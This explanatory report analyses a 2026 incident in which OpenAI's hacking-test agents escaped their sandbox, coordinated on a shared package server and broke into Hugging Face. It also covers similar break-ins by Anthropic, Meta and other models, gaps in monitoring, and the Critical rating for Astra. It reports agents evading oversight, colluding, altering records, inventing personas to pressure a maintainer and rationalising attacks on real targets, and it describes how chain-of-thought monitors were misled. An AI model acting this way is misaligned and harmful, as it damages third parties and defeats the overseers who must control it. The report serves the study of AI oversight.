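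The result suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on context and that fairly simple measures can suppress much of it. But OpenAI calls the Codex experiments preliminary and says the rate "can" fall this far, which may be the best case. It doesn't give the original rate or name the model it tested. OpenAI had stopped all use of the internal research model by 25 July, so the figure may come from a different model.

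A hundredfold reduction would also not necessarily have cut the number of attackers from roughly 700 to about seven, because agents copied one another. A single agent found the credentials and the way into Hugging Face's servers that hundreds then used. With tens of thousands of agents running, even a low rate can produce one that makes such a discovery. But if nearly all the agents had kept to their tasks, there might have been no message board on which to share it.

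A prompt also leaves the model's training unchanged. The agents in July already had an instruction to use only the intended flaw, and they spent days trying to get around it. OpenAI's product setup evidently works much better than that single instruction did, but its results do not show whether it would keep working over several days on an impossible task while hundreds of other agents argued for an attack.

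### Was it a rare coincidence?

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It lists impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages that led agents away from their goals as causes.

OpenAI's findings suggest that these factors were fairly ordinary. The company had trained the model to be persistent, and it says it cannot easily remove broken tasks from its training. Probing and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication had increased during training, before the July test began.

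The factors also reinforced one another, so they were much more likely to occur together than unrelated events would be. Impossible tasks gave persistent agents a reason to probe their surroundings, and the probing led them to the package server, where they found other agents with the same problem.

Parts of the pattern also appeared outside the July attack, in the misuse of Hugging Face accounts in May, the first takeover of the package server in June, and the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster by agents running a different model.

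OpenAI's description has some support. Improvised communication was rare in training, most cheating was far simpler than this, and few users would run tens of thousands of agents for days with the safeguards off. "Rare" fairly describes the size of the attack and its spread to another company, but not the behaviour behind it, which OpenAI had unintentionally been rewarding for weeks before the test. OpenAI's blog post of the same day is less reassuring than its technical report. In the post, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says it is changing how it trains its models as well as how it contains them.

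## Why did OpenAI notice so late?

OpenAI staff saw the first signs of trouble more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, but the company did not learn of the attack until a week after it ended. Most of the delay came from two failures. OpenAI was not running its automated monitors of models' reasoning on the hacking tests, and what some employees noticed did not reach the leaders who could have acted on it.

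### The warnings, in order

The earliest known warning came around 26 May, the day agents first reached the internet through the package server. OpenAI says an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The company has not said which team or what it did next. Agents kept using the board for more than five weeks, and by 17 June they were also exchanging messages on a second package server.

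On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Agents had taken administrator control of the package server the evening before. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on this decision and the sighting in May.

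OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Exploring OpenAI's network was not part of any agent's task, but the staff may have thought that hacking was normal in a hacking test.

The package server failed late on 4 July, a Saturday and a public holiday in the United States, and OpenAI opened a security incident the following evening (UTC). WIRED noted in August that OpenAI had not explained why the alert took a day. All three security alerts that OpenAI describes, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on weekends, though the company has not said whether staffing played a part.

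This time the responders found unauthorised accounts and changes on the server, so they knew something had taken it over. They closed the flaw, reported it to JFrog (the maker of the server software) and rebuilt the server. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge did not know about the message board, although on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier. WIRED reported that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, later wrote on X that he and his colleagues had not known about the agents' secret messages at the time.

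Agents got back on the internet through a different flaw less than two days after the rebuild. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to get online, before the agent found another way. The block could have warned staff, but OpenAI mentions no alert between the agents' return and 19 July.

Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July gave OpenAI another chance to make the connection, but OpenAI responded only as a customer worried about its own data. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, Hugging Face said it had found the name of OpenAI's package server during its investigation. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the name, or whether anyone mentioned it when the companies first spoke on 17 July.

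The alert that finally led to the cause came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the day agents took over one of OpenAI's own clusters. It concerned unusual use of accounts connected with the package server, not Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later and found the link to Hugging Face the next day. If the agents had done nothing more after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face instead.

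### How long the delay was

Eight days, seven hours and 25 minutes passed between the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's secrets, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the alert of 19 July. The gap is much longer if one counts from the agents' first unauthorised steps inside OpenAI:

| Event (UTC) | Time until the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|
| First message on the message board, 12 May, 17:06 | 67 days 19 hours |
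| First internet access through the package server, 26 May, 18:24 | 53 days 18 hours |
| Administrator control of the package server, 26 June, 20:15 | 22 days 16 hours |
| First leak of Hugging Face's secrets, 11 July, 04:38 | 8 days 7 hours |
| First commands on a Hugging Face server, 11 July, 16:07 | 7 days 20 hours |

Even a much shorter delay would have been too long to prevent the first commands on a Hugging Face server, which the agents ran about eleven and a half hours after the leak. OpenAI would have had to notice the leak and stop the agents before then. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls real-time or near-real-time monitoring critical because a future attack could hit a bank or a hospital.

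OpenAI seems to have been slow to notice other incidents too. On 16 September it published six more cases of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed them in the previous six months. But *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in one case, models uploaded material to public websites in October and January. If both descriptions are right, OpenAI noticed the October upload more than four months after it happened.

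The Australian government has complained that OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the country's national health-care system, according to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. That is a longer wait than Hugging Face's. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for some of that time. The company has since been reviewing logs of agent activity back to January 2026, so it may find more cases.

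### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", OpenAI says.

The purpose of the test does not explain the gap in monitoring. Filters against hacking would have hidden how much the agents could do, but a monitor that only read their reasoning and alerted staff would not have stopped them from trying. WIRED also found that OpenAI was less clear about the gaps in monitoring than about the disabled safeguards.

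The technical report comes closest to explaining the delay when it says that OpenAI had mainly monitored employees' use of programming agents rather than research work. This monitoring did not cover the hacking tests, which also ran without the usual safeguards.

The gap may have extended to training. The message board began in training runs, and the company has not said whether its monitors covered those runs. Months before the attack, according to the New York Times, employees had warned executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company was not monitoring its models properly during training.

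That report is third-hand, taken from the summary of the MIT Technology Review article. In the same summary, an OpenAI spokesperson says the company keeps developing its security practices and recognises a need to move faster, which neither confirms nor denies the warning. If the employees did warn OpenAI's leaders, the leaders knew about part of the problem and had time to fix it.

### Why the warnings did not reach the right people

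The second failure was in the decision that followed the 27 June alert, so more monitoring alone would not have fixed it. The alert worked, and the responders understood much of what was going on. Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring systems were inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test, which is a fair description of the week of the attack but not of June.

WIRED asked OpenAI why employees who knew about the message board had apparently not told Stuckey and other leaders. A spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its blog post of the same day says they "should" have, and that weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs contributed to the incident. "Should" fits the record better, since staff had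 seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access before the end of May.

OpenAI probably noticed late partly because neither its security staff nor its alignment researchers were well placed to recognise the signs. Security staff look for intruders and software flaws, so a hijacked server looks to them like an ordinary break-in. Alignment researchers study why models misbehave and see agents cheat in training all the time, so a few stray notes on a shared server may not have seemed urgent. OpenAI says that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It made the same mistake with the attack itself, which it at first understood "primarily as a security issue", according to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

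This affected the repair of 5 and 6 July, when OpenAI closed one flaw and reset the credentials. That might have been enough against a single intruder, but OpenAI was dealing with agents that had spent weeks looking for ways out and sharing what they found, and its tests were about to start many more of them. Leaders who knew this would have had good reason to keep the tests switched off, or to cut the sandboxes off from the package server, as OpenAI did after 20 July.

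For the same reason, stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI would have had eleven days to investigate before the agents got back onto the internet, but that would have helped only if someone had looked into why the agents were talking to each other. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy asked WIRED why OpenAI wasn't monitoring the tests long before the breakout, if it had signs that agents were attacking the package server.

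### Would the current monitors have caught it?

OpenAI says if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company bases this claim on retrospective tests, in which it found its monitors "very effective" at flagging activity related to the incident.

The claim is probably roughly right. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and OpenAI found no case in which their attempts to alter their own records changed the logs that its monitors read. Hundreds of agents were involved, and a monitor had to catch only one to raise the alarm.

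The evidence OpenAI has published is still weak. The company does not say whether the "currently deployed" system includes the tuning it did with hindsight for its review of past runs. If it does, the result mostly shows that the monitors can detect an attack their developers had already studied, and the next incident may look different.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal in a hacking test because agents that follow the rules also reason about breaking into software and finding passwords. A monitor that flagged all such reasoning would have caught the attack, but it would also have flagged tens of thousands of agents, giving staff too many alerts to handle.

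An alert "more than a day" before the first leak of Hugging Face's secrets could have come as late as the early hours of 10 July. By then, agents had been on the internet for two days and had taken over the customer's application on Modal. The monitors might well have raised the alarm sooner, but the claim as worded doesn't establish that they would have protected Modal's customer.

An alert only helps if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff received one on 27 June but let the run continue. On 19 July they took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, which would have been fast enough with a day's warning.

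OpenAI could make the claim much more convincing by taking a version of the monitors from before the attack, running it on the July records, and publishing when the first alert came and how many false alerts came with it. It could also let outsiders repeat the test, such as METR's investigators, who already had many of the transcripts. To learn whether the monitors can catch something new, OpenAI would need to try them on incidents that nobody had used to tune them, and to hold unannounced drills that include the people who respond to alerts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, lists checks that go well beyond replaying a single known attack: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal activity, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system.

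### New rules for responding to incidents

OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. In August it said it was adding a misalignment protocol to the plan, but it still described much of that protocol in the future tense.

The protocol will sort incidents by severity and specify which behaviours staff must escalate at each level. OpenAI names three examples: attempts to get around technical boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls. The first two would have covered what the team saw in late May and what the responders found on 27 June. Employee reports will go through the same process as automated alerts.

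OpenAI will also specify which teams, including security and safety, must take part in a response, so that neither handles a case like this alone. It has not published the names or job titles of those responsible. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September that research and security teams now communicate more clearly and hand cases over faster, according to *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks*.

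The protocol is also meant to establish who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify affected companies and approve a restart. Restart approval matters because OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July without understanding what the agents had been doing. The company is building tools that let responders halt all tests of a given type at once.

On 27 June, the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts from its new chain-of-thought monitors, unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. Under that rule, deciding that a real alert was harmless would not have been enough to let the run continue. But the 27 June alert came from a conventional security tool, and OpenAI describes the rule only for the chain-of-thought monitors.

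In September, OpenAI added a way for employees to get incidents published. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment for review by the safety and alignment teams, and that those who want a case disclosed but are overruled can take it to senior leadership. OpenAI says it will publish clear cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. If the team that saw the message board in late May had been able to use this process, the public might have heard about it by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack.

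Complex cases that involve other companies will take longer, and legal or security obligations can further delay publication of the details. The September process covers only what OpenAI tells the public, so an employee who sees agents passing notes and wants the run stopped still depends on the August protocol.

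## Did other companies' models do the same?

Models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests in 2026, and an OpenAI model did so again at an outside testing company. These cases were smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, and none involved hundreds of agents working together. In most of them, someone had left the internet connection open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment.

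### Tests with the internet left on

All of these break-ins happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking skills of AI models for their developers. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. As in ExploitGym, the model had to retrieve a flag, here by breaking into a fictional target. In their instructions, Anthropic and OpenAI wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

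Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases, each with a different version of Claude. Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. When it failed, it came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. It did this in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic added that in one run the model had also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted an account.

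Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, so that its fictional target would install it. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI removed it after about an hour. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. One system leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's database.

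The third model, an internal research model, lost its target when the test shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched for the target online, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into systems unrelated to the exercise. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times. During the incident, it took control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

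OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case on 4 August. One of its models confused a fictional target with a real website of the same name, broke in through a basic flaw and used credentials it found to operate the site. Irregular has found no effects beyond the site's own data. Anthropic saw traces of other intruders, which it suspects were AI agents, on the site that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked. The two sites could be the same, but neither company has named the site its model attacked.

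Meta has published much less. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), Meta disclosed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an outside organisation during a capture-the-flag test. Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular and said the model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular told Reuters this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* adds that the model changed the victim's internal systems. Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) calls Meta's statement brief and vague.

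### A test by the British government

The other testing partner in OpenAI's post was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Unlike in the Irregular cases, AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools. The agents had to break through a set of simulated networks and retrieve a flag.

AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because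 people were careful.

One agent in this test also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. This resembles the message board on OpenAI's package server, except that here the agents came from competing companies. GPT-5.6 Sol also placed attack material on a server that it had opened to the internet, but the set-up did not work.

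AISI started the test four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. AISI acknowledges that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

### Forms and restrictions on live websites

In October, Anthropic reported milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes Claude running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and getting around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins.

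The best-known case involved the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form to say it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. The police said they learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

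Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to persistence: Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The false tip fits this less well, since it took no hacking skill and filling in forms was close to what the model had been asked to do. OpenAI's August monitoring rule applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a similar rule would probably not have covered Haiku 4.5.

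*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### How the cases came to light

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led to most of the other discoveries. Anthropic began searching 141,006 old test runs on 23 July and had found three cases by 24 July. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about the website on 29 July. Meta probably learned of its case through the same chain of notifications, though it did not explain this in its statement.

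| Case | What exposed it | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 at Irregular | A further search by Anthropic in August | About seven months |
| Three other Claude models at Irregular | Anthropic's review, 24 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| OpenAI model at Irregular | Notice from Irregular, 29 July | Not published |
| Muse Spark 1.1 at Irregular | Not published | Not published |
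| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Alert about unusual data transfers, 28 July | Three days at most |
| False tip to the police | Anthropic, which told the police on 7 October | At most 81 days |

OpenAI's eight-day delay over Hugging Face looks short compared with Anthropic's. Anthropic could initially reach two of the affected organisations, and they had not noticed anything either. Its first search also missed a set of runs with internet access, including the January run. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

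AISI stopped its tests the fastest, within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, after an agent had approached real people.

### Faulty tests or misbehaving models?

The cases at Irregular would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, so in July Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that description in September, after experiments showed that its models had explained away strong evidence that they were on the real internet.

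In one experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence that the model had seen during its run, piece by piece. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified it as real about 1% of the time. Early on, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet was simulated.

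Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there. This is the strongest evidence that the false instructions do not fully explain what Mythos 5 did.

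Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It acted against the site in about 69% of replays. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Clearer rules would probably have prevented this attack.

The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, though Anthropic had presented it in July as an encouraging sign. In replays from the same point, the model stopped only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic gave it a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it used that option every time, within four turns of losing its target. OpenAI's agents had also had no such option in July.

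The AISI case is harder to blame on a faulty test. Some prompts wrongly made the task look impossible, and none told the agents how they could use the internet. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI does not yet know when Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. If it thought they were part of the simulation, it was using the fake identities as a tactic in a game, though Anthropic's findings give reason to doubt how sincere such a belief would be.

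The companies have published too little about the reasoning of Meta's model and OpenAI's model at Irregular to tell whether the models knew their targets were real. The Hugging Face attack remains the clearest case of agents knowingly crossing a boundary, because they had to break out of their test first and many noted that the target was outside their task.

Anthropic also tested directly whether its models would repeat that attack. It built a simplified simulation with an impossible task, a package server and a message board where other agents had left notes. None of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's view that rewarded cheating contributed to the real attack. The results are weaker evidence that Claude would not behave this way,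 because the simulation did not reproduce thousands of agents working for days.

### Which cases would monitoring address?

Anthropic's monitoring had much the same gap as OpenAI's. Anthropic already monitored its staff's use of programming agents, but it acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this monitoring had missed evaluations, especially outside ones. For most tests, it had reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

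When Anthropic ran its monitors on the first three incidents, the new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards did worse, flagging about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5's reasoning had led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions.

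However, hiding the reasoning from the monitor does not always work. The monitor flagged the internal research model only because the model had written about the harm it was causing. When given the actions alone, the monitor flagged nothing. A developer may need to run checks both with and without the reasoning. This matters for OpenAI too, whose monitors also read the chain of thought.

Live monitoring, which AISI is now introducing, would probably have helped there, because the agent spent a long time on activity that was plainly outside the simulated networks. An alert after the false tip would have come too late, because a single form submission caused the damage. Preventing that requires either checking each action before it happens or blocking access to live websites. Anthropic chose to block access for its evaluations.

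### METR's list of 44 incidents

Similar behaviour had turned up inside AI companies before the summer. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, documents 44 incidents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and non-public information for the report. METR selected cases in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In these cases, agents escaped from sandboxes, gave themselves extra access rights, invented results and tried to cover up what they had done.

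The list shows that models from more than one company behaved this way, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require the number of runs in which an agent could have misbehaved, and the list leaves out runs in which nothing happened. It also includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported, so a company that searches its records thoroughly may look worse than one that does not.

Even where the number of runs is known, the rate depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of 43 runs at AISI, or about one in five. The review covered several models and many tests in which internet access may have been properly blocked, while the AISI runs came from one difficult exercise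 with internet access, where some agents built on what earlier ones had left. Neither rate is much help in estimating how often an agent would do this in ordinary use.

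## Did Astra reach the Critical threshold, and what followed from that?

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for hacking, the first of its models to do so. It had said 25 days earlier that it could not rule this out. It released Astra two days after the announcement but blocked ordinary users from most of the model's advanced hacking ability. OpenAI made both the classification and the release decision under its Preparedness Framework, which it wrote and applies itself.

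### The framework and its two levels

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The framework set separate limits for releasing a model and for training it further, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI could release only models that it rated medium risk or lower with their safeguards in place.

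OpenAI replaced the first version of its framework in April 2025. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. It deals only with "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It dropped the low and medium levels and kept High and Critical. A High model significantly increases existing dangers, while a Critical model could create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

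The second version also replaced the cap on release with a condition. OpenAI may now release a High or Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The safeguards must be ready before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

### What makes a model Critical for hacking

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with suitable tools and no human intervention, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them. Hardened systems have extra protection against attack. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

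Fifteen months before agents took over one of its clusters, OpenAI warned that one person or group with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems "or OpenAI infrastructure".

OpenAI's main duty is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Another passage calls for extra safeguards and "extreme caution" with models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

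The framework doesn't define the Critical standard. An appendix lists the security practices that OpenAI requires for High models, such as strict limits on access and round-the-clock monitoring of security logs, but there is no equivalent list for Critical. OpenAI therefore decides what would be enough to end its duty to halt.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls. This partial pause can be reconciled with the clause, because OpenAI had not yet decided that Astra was Critical and could also treat the new controls as the missing standard. OpenAI did not explain in its August posts how it read the clause.

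The July hacking tests raise a similar question about High models. The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment before any "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High for hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High when OpenAI ran it in the large July tests with few safeguards. OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment, but the tests posed the danger that the rule was meant to address.

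### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI doesn't rely on test scores alone to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced the hedged statements of August with a firm one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) repeated it at the release on 3 September.

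The fullest account of the tests is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release. OpenAI also rated Astra High for biological and chemical abilities and below High for AI self-improvement. These are the hacking tests for which it gives scores for both models in the text:

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
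| Sandbox Bench | Break through 22 pieces of software modelled on OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks with many steps | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI ran the first two tests. Irregular, the testing company whose exercises had let several models onto the internet by mistake, ran the other two and reported that it did so without public internet access.

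SRE-Bench is hard to pass from memory, because its programs come from 19 private projects and a model has to meet six separate objectives on each one. Astra also used about a quarter as many tokens (the word fragments a model produces) as GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes attacks cheaper. Irregular estimated that each successful solution in its tests cost about a third as much with Astra, assuming equal prices per token.

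Sandbox Bench is the test most relevant to what happened in July. It covers the kinds of software that run agents' code, read their files and control their access to the internet. Astra beat four of the five programs that run code, five of the fourteen that read files and one of the three that control internet access. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. OpenAI stresses that further layers of security surround these programs, but Astra could get through the first layer far more often than its predecessor.

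Astra's most striking score was 100% on ExploitBench, which it achieved even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. The benchmark contains 41 publicly known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model gets a description of each flaw and the code that repaired it, and earns partial credit for progress towards a working attack. The score is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI thinks Astra may have seen some of these old flaws in training. In one case, the model failed with the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

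OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the program much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days that nobody had asked it to look for and used them in its attacks. These results are better evidence of skill because the model could not have memorised the answers.

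OpenAI also reused ExploitGym, in an updated version with 869 tasks. This time the test environment stayed offline and agents could not install software during a run. A second AI model checked whether each attack had used the intended flaw, a check the agents in July had wrongly believed they faced. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used fewer tokens.

### Attacks on a real browser and operating system

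For the tests closest to the Critical definition, OpenAI gave Astra two hardened targets, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and told it to find new flaws and break in. Astra had the source code, web access, common research tools and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the research.

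Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack. It succeeded 12 hours later. According to OpenAI's post of 1 September, the attack let Astra run commands on the computer once the browser opened a prepared file.

Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control. OpenAI's post describes Astra combining several flaws to do this, but the system card says Astra found several and needed only one for the finished attack. OpenAI has withheld the products' names while their makers repair the flaws, so outsiders cannot yet judge how hard the targets were to attack.

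### How well does the evidence fit the definition?

OpenAI does not say which of the two conditions Astra met. Its summary is that Astra can attack "many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", which is close to the first condition but slightly looser than that condition's wording, "without human intervention". In the browser test, for instance, people noticed the missing protections and set the second task.

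It is harder to establish that Astra meets the "many" part of the threshold. OpenAI describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. Irregular also reports zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that would have let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the seven hardest FrontierCyber tasks.

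In the system card, OpenAI also gives no cybersecurity score that would suggest a model had reached a threshold, though it gives one for each biology test. It reports the hacking results and then its conclusion.

OpenAI treats every test result as a minimum, since attackers may have better tools and would not stop after 41 hours with a browser. Astra can clearly do what the first condition describes against some important systems, and OpenAI judged that these were enough to count as "many". That was the cautious choice, because the Critical rating brings stricter duties.

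### Who may use Astra's hacking skills?

For users with ordinary access, Astra refuses most advanced hacking work, and filters check its output. Only a few testers had full access at first. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that these testers protect critical infrastructure and include the US government. OpenAI declined to name the organizations.

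The next group gets access through Daybreak Blue, one of two tiers for approved defenders that OpenAI introduced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Organizations can apply for their teams. Individuals can verify their identity and request access, but they must also turn on stronger account security. OpenAI says it is taking further steps to keep out high-risk organizations and countries.

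Astra completes far more requests of some kinds through Daybreak Blue. It completed 92% of requests to build a demonstration attack that proves a flaw is real, compared with 2.4% under ordinary access. For authorised test attacks on a defender's own systems, the share rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. But on a broader set of advanced hacking requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

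OpenAI had been much less restrictive with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less capable model that it rated High and gave to defenders in August. That model responded to 95% of advanced requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows that a newer specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November.

When OpenAI's monitoring marks an account as high-risk, Astra switches to a stricter setting and refuses most "dual-use" requests (those that could serve defence or attack), which it would normally accept. OpenAI also looks at a longer stretch of the user's activity, because someone can split an attack into harmless-looking pieces across several conversations. It may then ask the user to apply for trusted access, restrict the account or ban it. OpenAI admits that these measures are coarse and will affect some legitimate defenders.

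### What the 91.5% refusal rate measures

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt written to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Forlini points out that Astra still complied with the other 8.5%.

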